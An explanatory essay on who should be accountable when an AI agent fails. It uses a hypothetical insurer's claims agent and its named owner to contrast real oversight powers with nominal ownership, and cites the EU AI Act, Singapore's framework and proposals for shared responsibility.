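The article on the expert panel advises naming a human accountable for every decision. It also advises companies to "govern the system, not the agent", which spreads responsibility among the developers, the deploying company and the people who decided what the agent was for. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name someone much more easily than it can organise this shared responsibility.

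Suppose an insurer names an employee, Okafor, as the owner of an agent that settles travel claims. She can read its logs, require a human to review refusals, and switch it off. Before the launch, she asks how it handles handwritten receipts. Nobody has tested this, so she delays the launch for two weeks while the developers run tests, which show that the agent rejects nearly all handwritten receipts. Naming an owner prevented harm in this case because someone had a reason to ask about the receipts and the power to delay the launch.

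Now suppose that Okafor receives only a monthly total of refusals, and only the supplier can change the settings. The agent rejects 300 valid claims before a journalist notices. Okafor's name is on the form, so the insurer tells the journalist that she was accountable. *When Agent Accountability Lands on Managers* (digidai, 2026) describes how a manager in this position becomes "the person who should have known". Okafor could hardly have known from a monthly total that the claims were valid, and she could have done little about it because she couldn't change the settings.

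The same name appears on the form in both cases, so a regulator has to look at what the owner can do. *Responsibility Before Automation* (executablecompany) notes that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. It suggests asking what the person can see, what they can change and what happens when they say no. The last question matters because an owner who can technically stop a launch, but would lose her job for doing so, has little authority. *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (Software Architecture Gathering, 2026) describes a similar standard in Singapore's framework for AI agents, which combines human understanding, the capacity to intervene and traceability.

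Another approach is to stop looking for one person to blame. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility", in which teams reconstruct how a failure happened and share ownership of it. The same article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opens with the Uber crash in Tempe and refers to an "inability to name a single culprit", although prosecutors did single out the safety driver.

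Under shared ownership, a victim may write to six teams, each of which assumes that another will reply. An insurer could avoid this by making Okafor the customers' contact and recording which decisions other people made. If she had asked for a test of handwritten receipts and her manager had refused, the record would show it.
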